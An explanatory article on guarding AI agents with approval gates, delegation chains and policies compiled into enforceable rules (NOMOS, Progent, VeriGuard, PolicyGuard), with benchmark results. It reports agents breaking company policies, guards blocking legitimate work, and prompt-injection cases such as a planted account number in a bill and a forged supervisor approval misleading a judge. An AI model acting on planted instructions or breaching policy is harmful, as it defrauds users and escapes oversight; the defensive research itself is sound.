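The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps they trusted requests more after setting rules, but the study can't show this. It was also a simulation, so no one's real messages were at risk.

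All this makes Trident's perfect reviewer look unrealistic, so the results for a user who approves everything are a better guide. Those are still good, with under 5% of attacks succeeding in the main tests and 10% for the strongest attack designed against Trident. Trident asks the user only about once per task, which should also help. It does much worse when the user gives an instruction like "do what this email says". On those few tasks, 14–28% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything.

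### Asking the right person

A customer who wants $500 will approve a $500 refund however well the prompt describes it. The question has to go to a manager, who may not answer for hours. In June 2026 the OpenID Foundation adopted a working draft for this situation, in which the decision point's answer amounts to "not yet". The draft, McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, extends the Foundation's standard exchange between gates and decision points. The refund would go as follows:

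1. The gate asks whether the agent may refund $500 on booking 4471.
2. The decision point refuses, but adds that somebody could approve the request.
3. The gate submits a request for approval and receives a reference number.
4. A manager approves it through the company's usual process.
5. The gate asks the decision point again and attaches the approval.
6. The decision point checks the approval against the current rules, then allows or refuses the refund.

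The reply in step 2 could be:

```
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-4471-a",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "manager_approval",
      "expires_at": "2026-12-05T15:10:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The decision is still false, so the gate must block the refund for now. The approval alone doesn't release the money, because the decision point can refuse at step 6 if the fraud system has flagged the booking in the meantime. The decision point must also be able to look up the approval or verify its signature, to rule out a forgery.

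The company must still be careful about what an approval covers. By default, an approval applies to the same person, action and resource, plus any context details the decision point has listed as relevant. In the mapping for the refund tool shown earlier, the amount is part of the context. If the company forgets to list it, a manager's approval of a $500 refund would also cover a $900 refund. Even with the amount listed, the agent could reuse the approval until it expires, as with Dogwood, so the policy should also check what the company has already paid.

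McGuinness notes that one broad approval can replace many narrow ones, which matters for agents that are often refused. A broad approval would spare managers the fatigue that Anthropic measured, but they would be approving refunds they had never seen. Rule (2) exists to make a manager look at each large refund, so the company should keep approvals under that rule narrow.

Under the draft, each company decides who approves what and how the request looks to the approver. The working group has not yet tested whether software from different suppliers can work together.

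### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the booking agent passes refund requests to a payments agent, which also serves the finance department and may refund up to $5,000. If the gate checks only the payments agent's limit, the customer gets a $500 refund without a manager's approval. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its legitimate powers for the wrong party. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists it among the threats to software that runs agents, along with helper agents that can do more than the user expected.

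The gate needs to know on whose behalf the payments agent is acting. In McGuinness's draft, a request for approval can carry the whole chain:

```
"subject": {"type": "user", "id": "customer-88"},
"client": {
  "actor": {
    "id": "payments-agent",
    "type": "ai_agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "booking-agent",
      "iss": "https://travel.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is the customer, the actor is the agent making the call, and the nested "act" names the agent that passed on the work. An agent could write anything in these fields, so the approval service must check that the caller's credentials support every link in the chain. It may use unverified names only in its records.

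The draft doesn't specify what limit applies to a chain of agents. The narrowing rule suggests allowing only what every agent in the chain may do, which would bring the refund limit back to $200 without a manager. But the booking agent passes on refunds because it can't make payments, so applying the rule to each tool would defeat the purpose of delegation. The company would do better to apply the rule to effects, such as the amount refunded to a customer, and let the agents have different tools.

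Agents working together must also share running totals and records of where data came from. If each agent keeps its own count, two agents can each refund $200 on the same booking. In Trident's multi-agent version, all agents share one monitor, one root policy and one set of budgets. Each agent sees the user's original request alongside its own part of the work, and untrusted text stays hidden as it passes between them. The researchers tested this version with a coordinator that gave tasks to specialist agents. With every approval request granted, 1.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 36.7% when the same agents had no defence. The agents also completed more tasks under attack with Trident, 55.6% compared with 45.6%. The test was a single run with GPT-4.1 and one style of attack.

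A shared monitor is practical inside one company, but if the booking agent passes a request to a hotel chain's agent, the two companies will probably have separate gates and records. Out-of-band enforcement doesn't protect messages between agents, and it can govern the second agent's calls only if the platform reliably identifies that agent. The travel company's rules don't bind the hotel's gate, so that gate would have to rely on the verified chain and any signed approval that came with the request.

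## Can written policies be compiled into rules that software enforces?

The gates in the last two sections enforce formal rules, but most companies only have a written policy. A language model could translate that policy into formal rules once, before the agent starts work, and a gate could then enforce them without using a model. The company could inspect the translation beforehand, and no forged hotel email could influence it. A mistake in the translation would also be the same in every conversation, which makes it easier to find than an agent's occasional lapse.

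But a gate applies a mistranslated rule to every customer. *NOMOS*, a paper from the company Corners, measures how often a model gets the translation wrong and how many of those mistakes ordinary software can catch.

### How NOMOS compiles a policy

The compiler works in four steps, and only the second uses a model:

1. *Parse.* A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. *Extract.* A model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the rule should cover. It does this five times.
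3. *Check.* A program repairs or rejects rules that can't work, then keeps those that most of the five runs produced.
4. *Emit.* A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and logs every repair and rejection.

A person has to prepare the list of conditions for each kind of business. For an airline, a shop and a phone company, the researchers wrote 34 conditions, such as "the booking is basic economy", with code to test each one. They also recorded which details of a tool call each condition depends on, and which tools can change whether it holds.

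The airline's policy, for example, includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". In simplified form, the compiled rule is:

```
block   update_reservation_flights
while   cabin_is_basic_economy
```

Other rules block a tool *until* a condition is met, such as the customer confirming the action. If the gate lacks the relevant fact, an "until" rule blocks the call and a "while" rule lets it through, so the compiler generally uses "until" rules for confirmations and authorisations.

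The travel company could compile rule (2) this way if a programmer first wrote a condition that looked up the manager's approval. Rule (5) would have to stay in the system prompt, because no condition on such a list could test for pestering.

While the agent is working, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages. If a forged note convinces the booking agent that a manager has approved a refund, the agent saying so doesn't count as an approval.

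### Faulty rules

The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer first, by finding the customer's ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. But the agent needs two of those tools to authenticate anyone, so it could never have started. NOMOS repairs such a rule by subtracting the tools that can satisfy its condition:

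```
blocked   = {find_user_id_by_email, find_user_id_by_name_zip,
             get_order_details, cancel_pending_order, ...}
satisfies = {find_user_id_by_email, find_user_id_by_name_zip}

repaired  = blocked − satisfies
```

This deadlock appeared in 4 of the 53 candidate rules for the shop. Altogether, 37% of the airline's candidates and 13% of the shop's had a structural fault:

| Fault | Airline, 79 candidates | Shop, 53 candidates |
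|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| The rule depends on a detail that the tool call doesn't contain | 8 | 1 |
| No tool could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

The compiler merged duplicate rules from the five runs and dropped those that too few runs produced, leaving ten rules for the airline and five for the shop.

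The structural checks only compare names in a rule with names in the list of tools, so they need neither a solver nor a model. They take little compute, but the compiler depends on them. When the researchers compiled another batch of candidates without any checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work.

Using a stronger model to extract the rules didn't remove the problem. A leading commercial model produced 91 candidate rules for the airline, six of which depended on details missing from the tool call. It also produced a rule that required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could run. The airline had no tool for authenticating anyone, so the rule would have blocked all 14.

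The checks don't find every deadlock. Two rules can each pass on their own and still cause a deadlock when combined, if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

A compiled rule can also run as written but misstate the policy. The phone company's policy requires the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler produced a rule that bans sending a payment request *while* a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The researchers caught the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. The ban would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had succeeded. This kind of replay finds rules that block too much, but not rules that block too little.

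### Results on customer-service tasks

The researchers tested the gate on τ²-bench, whose simulated airline and shop come with their own written policies. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a small open model that had also compiled the rules. They repeated the airline test with Llama 3.3 70B, using the same compiled rules. To avoid judging the gate by its own rules, they wrote a separate set by hand, with 16 rules for the airline and 11 for the shop. These are the shares of data-changing tool calls that broke one of the handwritten rules:

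| Test | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline, Gemma, looser reading of one clause | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Shop, Gemma | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Shop, Gemma, looser reading | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Airline, Llama | 86.9% | 7.1% |

The clause with two readings requires the agent to list the details of a booking change and "obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed" before making it. Suppose the agent proposes to change a flight and add a bag, and the customer answers "yes". On the strict reading, the answer covers only the first change, and the agent must ask again before adding the bag, while on the looser reading it covers both. About 100 of the 353 calls in the airline test were violations on the strict reading but not on the looser one.

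A policy's author may never have noticed that a rule is ambiguous, and people following it could use common sense, but software has to adopt one reading. NOMOS requires a separate confirmation for each attempt the agent makes at a change, which is stricter than many customers would expect. In one conversation, the customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first attempt failed because of a formatting error. NOMOS blocked the second attempt because the customer had not confirmed again, and the agent gave up and passed the customer to a human.

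The handwritten rules also omit part of the clause. They check for a "yes" but not whether the agent first listed the details, because the researchers considered that impossible to check by machine.

The gate reduced violations on the airline tasks partly by stopping the agent from acting. The agent made 116 changes with the gate, compared with 353 without it. Its success rate per attempt still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though this could be chance. The share of tasks it would complete twice in a row rose from 27.4% to 40.6%, which is probably not chance. On the shop's tasks, the agent made nearly as many changes with the gate as without it, and its success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, well within the range of chance.

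Both models are much weaker than the leading ones, which break fewer rules unaided, so a company using a leading model should expect a smaller gain.

The gate can't enforce clauses that the compiler missed. The compiler produced candidates from only six of the eight sections of the airline's policy and eight of the twelve in the shop's. More than half of the shop's remaining violations were of two rules missing from the compiled set, one about where refunds may go and one against exchanging an item for itself. The researchers' handwritten rules at first covered these two points only partly, and correcting them raised the shop's measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

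### Rules from the request or rules from the policy

Progent, which the last section mentioned for letting a model rewrite its rules as it reads, starts from the user's request instead of a company policy. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe the process:

1. A model reads the request and lists the tool calls that the task should need.
2. A gate blocks every other call.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose a new policy.
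4. A solver checks whether the new policy allows anything that the old one didn't. If not, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise somebody, or a setting, has to approve it.

The solver addresses a flaw that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) pointed out in an earlier version, where text planted in a tool's result could lead the model to loosen the rules. In tests of the new version, only 6% of updates needed approval.

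Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, even when every expansion of the policy was approved automatically. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, but real users are likely to be less careful than a reviewer in an experiment.

The NOMOS researchers ran Progent themselves on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with Gemma as both the agent and the model that writes Progent's policies:

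| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent, generated policies | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Without an attack, Progent therefore lowered the completion rate for legitimate work by 16.7 percentage points, and NOMOS lowered it by 8.3. There were only 16 different tasks, so the difference between the two could be chance.

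Most of the attacks that got past Progent came from two tasks. In one, the user writes, "Can you please pay the bill 'bill-december-2023.txt' for me?" The request doesn't include an account number, so a policy based on the request has to let the agent pay an account it finds later. An attacker who plants a different account number in the bill can collect the money.

NOMOS enforced a rule from a written policy that the agent may pay only someone the user has named or someone in the account's transaction history. The attacker's account number and the bill's real one both appeared only in the file the agent read, so NOMOS blocked the legitimate payment along with the fraudulent one, and the bill went unpaid.

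A user's request shows what one task needs, while a company's policy contains limits that apply to every task, including limits the user wouldn't think to mention. Progent can also hold fixed rules like these, which its generated policies can't override, so a bank could include the rule about payees. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence for writing down standing rules, and weaker evidence about which software should enforce them.

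NOMOS also had an advantage in this test. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a page for each of its four settings. They revised the banking page after watching the agent do attack-free tasks, which makes the 8.3-point loss somewhat flattering to NOMOS. They also knew the benchmark's attacks when they wrote the rules, although a stronger attack they designed failed too. The airline and shop results don't have this weakness, because those policies came with their benchmark.

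### What the gate still let through

NOMOS's zero means that no attacker reached the goal set by the benchmark, but some unwanted payments still went out. One planted instruction told the agent to send the attacker a payment whose description revealed the account number of the user's dinner companion. In 8 of 288 trials, the agent instead paid somebody in the user's transaction history, nearly always the companion. With Llama as the agent, similar unwanted payments occurred in 11 of 140 trials, totaling $41,250. Four payments of $10,000 made up most of that total, in a task where the user had only asked a question.

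The payee clause allows these payments because the recipients were known. But the policy also forbids any change the user hasn't asked for, and a person applying that second clause would have stopped the payments. The compiled version of the second clause counts any payment to a known payee as requested, so it is less strict than the written policy.

An attacker might also try to become a known payee, for instance by sending the user a small payment to appear in the transaction history. AgentDojo's attacks can't do this, so the zero result doesn't cover it.

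The rule allowing only named or known targets works badly for an assistant that has to act on what it reads. On AgentDojo's office-chat tasks, NOMOS stopped every attack but cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3%. A request like "summarise the article Bob posted and send it to the team" requires the agent to open a link the user never named, and many attacks make it do the same. Completion fell by 22.5 percentage points on email and calendar tasks and by 5 on travel bookings. The travel company's agent mostly acts on bookings that customers identify themselves, so its drop would probably be near the low end of this range.

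### From English to Cedar

Amazon's gateway service has a model that converts English into Cedar. In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, an English instruction to let the user "refund-agent" process refunds below $500 becomes a Cedar rule equivalent to this one:

```
permit(
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
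  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
};
```

The English instruction already has the structure of a Cedar rule, with a principal, an action and a condition. AWS advises users to write this way and to avoid wording such as "when the amount is reasonable", or "A or B and C" without brackets, because the model would have to infer the meaning. AWS also tells users to check that the result matches their requirements.

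This saves people from learning Cedar's syntax, but they still have to make the policy precise, which is harder. The travel company's rule (1) would follow all of AWS's advice and still be ambiguous about what the $200 limit covers. The guide covers only Cedar, not the conditions on past events that Dogwood adds.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, start from the agent's prompt, its tool descriptions and the company's policy documents, which are less tidy material. One model drafts Cedar policies, and a critic sends them back for correction. According to *NOMOS*, the critic runs Cedar's analyser, which can detect rules that conflict or have no effect. On a benchmark of medical tasks, the resulting policies covered substantially more of the written rules than earlier handwritten enforcement did. This is an advantage because people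 who write rules by hand rarely get through a whole handbook. But the analyser can't check whether a consistent rule is what the handbook's author intended.

### Proving the code correct

VeriGuard, a system from Google, goes further than checking for conflicts. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write each policy as a Python function. A model also writes a contract for the function, which states what must be true before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. In the usual notation:

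{precondition} policy {postcondition}

For rule (1), the precondition could be that the amount is positive. The postcondition could be that if the function returns "allow", the amount is at most 200. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract for every possible input. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

The proof compares the function with the contract, and both are translations of the same English sentence. If the travel company meant $200 per booking and the models translated it as $200 per refund, the proof would still succeed because the function and the contract would agree. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's soundness depends on the user checking that the contract matches their intent.

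Before the proof, VeriGuard uses a model to look for ambiguities and ask the user about them. None of the other compilers in this section is described as doing this. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible answers itself.

On a benchmark of attacks on agents, VeriGuard cut the attacks' average success rate from between 50% and 64%, depending on the model, to zero. A simpler defence, which asked a model whether each action complied with the policy, also cut it to zero, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, they completed 63.3%, compared with 40.2% under the simpler defence.

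The proof may have contributed little to those results. The researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, and successful attacks fell to zero before they added the verifier. A proof could still matter for rare inputs that a benchmark doesn't include. While the agent works, VeriGuard also uses a model to read what the agent is doing and fill in the function's arguments. If that model reads a $900 refund as $90, a proven function will allow it.

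### Generating ODRL

Organisations that exchange terms in ODRL have the same translation problem, and few people can write ODRL. *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (2025) found that a model struggled when given only ODRL's formal vocabulary, and that plain-text explanations and real examples helped.

*AgentODRL* (Zhong, Huang and Du, 2025) divides the work of translating written policies into ODRL between several models. One splits a document that contains several policies into separate ones, such as a map agency's different terms for hobbyists and companies. Another handles cross-references by copying the text of each cited clause into the clause that cites it. A third writes the ODRL, and a validator returns it for correction until the syntax is right or eight attempts have failed.

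They scored the results on 770 test policies, once for grammar and once for meaning:

| Model that wrote the ODRL | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 92.0% | 72.4% |

The small model's output was mostly valid ODRL that left out or changed part of the original, so a company that only ran a validator would not notice the errors.

The score for meaning is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model extracted a list of points from each English policy, and two other models judged whether the ODRL covered them. No policy author took part, so if all the models misread a clause in the same way, the translation would still get a perfect score. A model had also generated most of the 770 policies from 70 originals.

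### Compiling duties

Most of these systems produce rules that allow or block an action. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), which is about voice assistants in cars, also compiles rules that require one. Its example is a policy that when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must "automatically close all windows if they are open more than 20%". A model first classifies this as an automatic action that the air-conditioning tool triggers. It then fills in a template, which could look like this with invented tool names:

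```
read    get_window_positions
find    window_*_position
test    > 20
then    set_window(window = *, position = 0)
```

The star stands for whichever windows match, so software can generate a separate duty for each open window. Neither Cedar nor NOMOS can express this. It would help with rule (4) only if a tool call revealed the leak, because only a tool call can trigger the rule.

The model compiles the policy at the start of a conversation, so people have little chance to review the rules before they take effect. That may be acceptable for car windows, but the travel company should compile its refund rules in advance.

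### Letting a model judge each call

The alternative is to compile the policy only partly. In PolicyGuard, each time the agent is about to make a call that changes something, a second model reads the written policy, a checklist that a model prepared from it, and the whole conversation. If a requirement isn't met, the second model blocks the call and returns instructions for the agent's next step.

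Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, argue that many rules depend on what people have said. They find that 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation, such as whether the agent offered insurance and the customer replied, or on earlier tool results. A guard that sees only the current call can't enforce these. Suppose that identical booking calls follow a customer's "yes" in 70% of cases. A guard that can't see the conversation must allow them all or block them all, so it will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

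They compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which compiles policies into Python checks that can't read the conversation. These are the shares of airline tasks on τ²-bench that agents completed correctly in all four attempts:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse, mainly by blocking legitimate changes. When Kang and colleagues stopped a simpler version of PolicyGuard from reading the conversation, the agent failed every attempt at a task that required a change.

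This is a good argument against guards that see only one call, but it applies less to NOMOS, whose gate keeps facts from earlier messages and results. The NOMOS researchers built their own version of PolicyGuard and found no significant difference in task success between it and the gate on the airline tasks. Their PolicyGuard took 74% longer per conversation and made 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations. With a small local model as the judge, it did significantly worse than the gate.

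False claims in a conversation can mislead a judge that reads it. When testers added a false claim that a supervisor had approved the request, the share of forbidden airline requests that PolicyGuard's agent handled correctly in all four attempts fell from 100% to 87.5%, which was still better than the 75% without a guard. The drop is a reason for the travel company to check a manager's approval in the database and use a judge for questions like whether a message is pestering.

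Kang and colleagues add that a deterministic check doesn't show that the policy was translated faithfully into the rule being checked. A judge avoids that risk by reading the original policy each time, but it may interpret the same clause differently in two conversations.

### Who checks the meaning?

An expert who reads the compiled rules can overlook the compiler's mistakes. NOMOS's rule on basic-economy bookings blocks every use of the tool that changes flights. The airline's policy lets basic-economy customers upgrade their cabin on the same flights, but upgrades require that tool too, so the gate refused upgrades it should have permitted. The researchers' handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it.

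A second model can't reliably judge compliance either. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of calls against the clauses in their handwritten rules, and it disagreed with the rules on 77 of 159. They had deliberately included many violations in the sample, so that rate isn't typical. In 43 of the disagreements, the model's interpretation of a clause differed from the one in the rules. In 30, the model got the facts wrong, for example by ruling that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. The handwritten rules were wrong in three cases, and one case was unresolved.

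Taking a majority vote over several translations removes random errors, but it can also hide an ambiguity. When NOMOS compiled its travel policy more than once, one version checked whether the user had specified the title of a calendar event, and another checked only that the user had asked for some change. Both versions passed the structural checks, but under the second, an attacker added an event to the calendar.

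Disagreements like this would be more useful as questions for the policy's author. Cedar's solver can already find a request that one version of a policy allows and another refuses. The travel company could compile its policy several times and ask the manager who wrote it about each request on which the versions differ: "A customer has already had $200 back on this booking and asks for another $50. May the agent pay?" The manager can answer that without reading Cedar. The company should put the answer into the written policy as well, so its staff and the agent work from the same rule as the gate.
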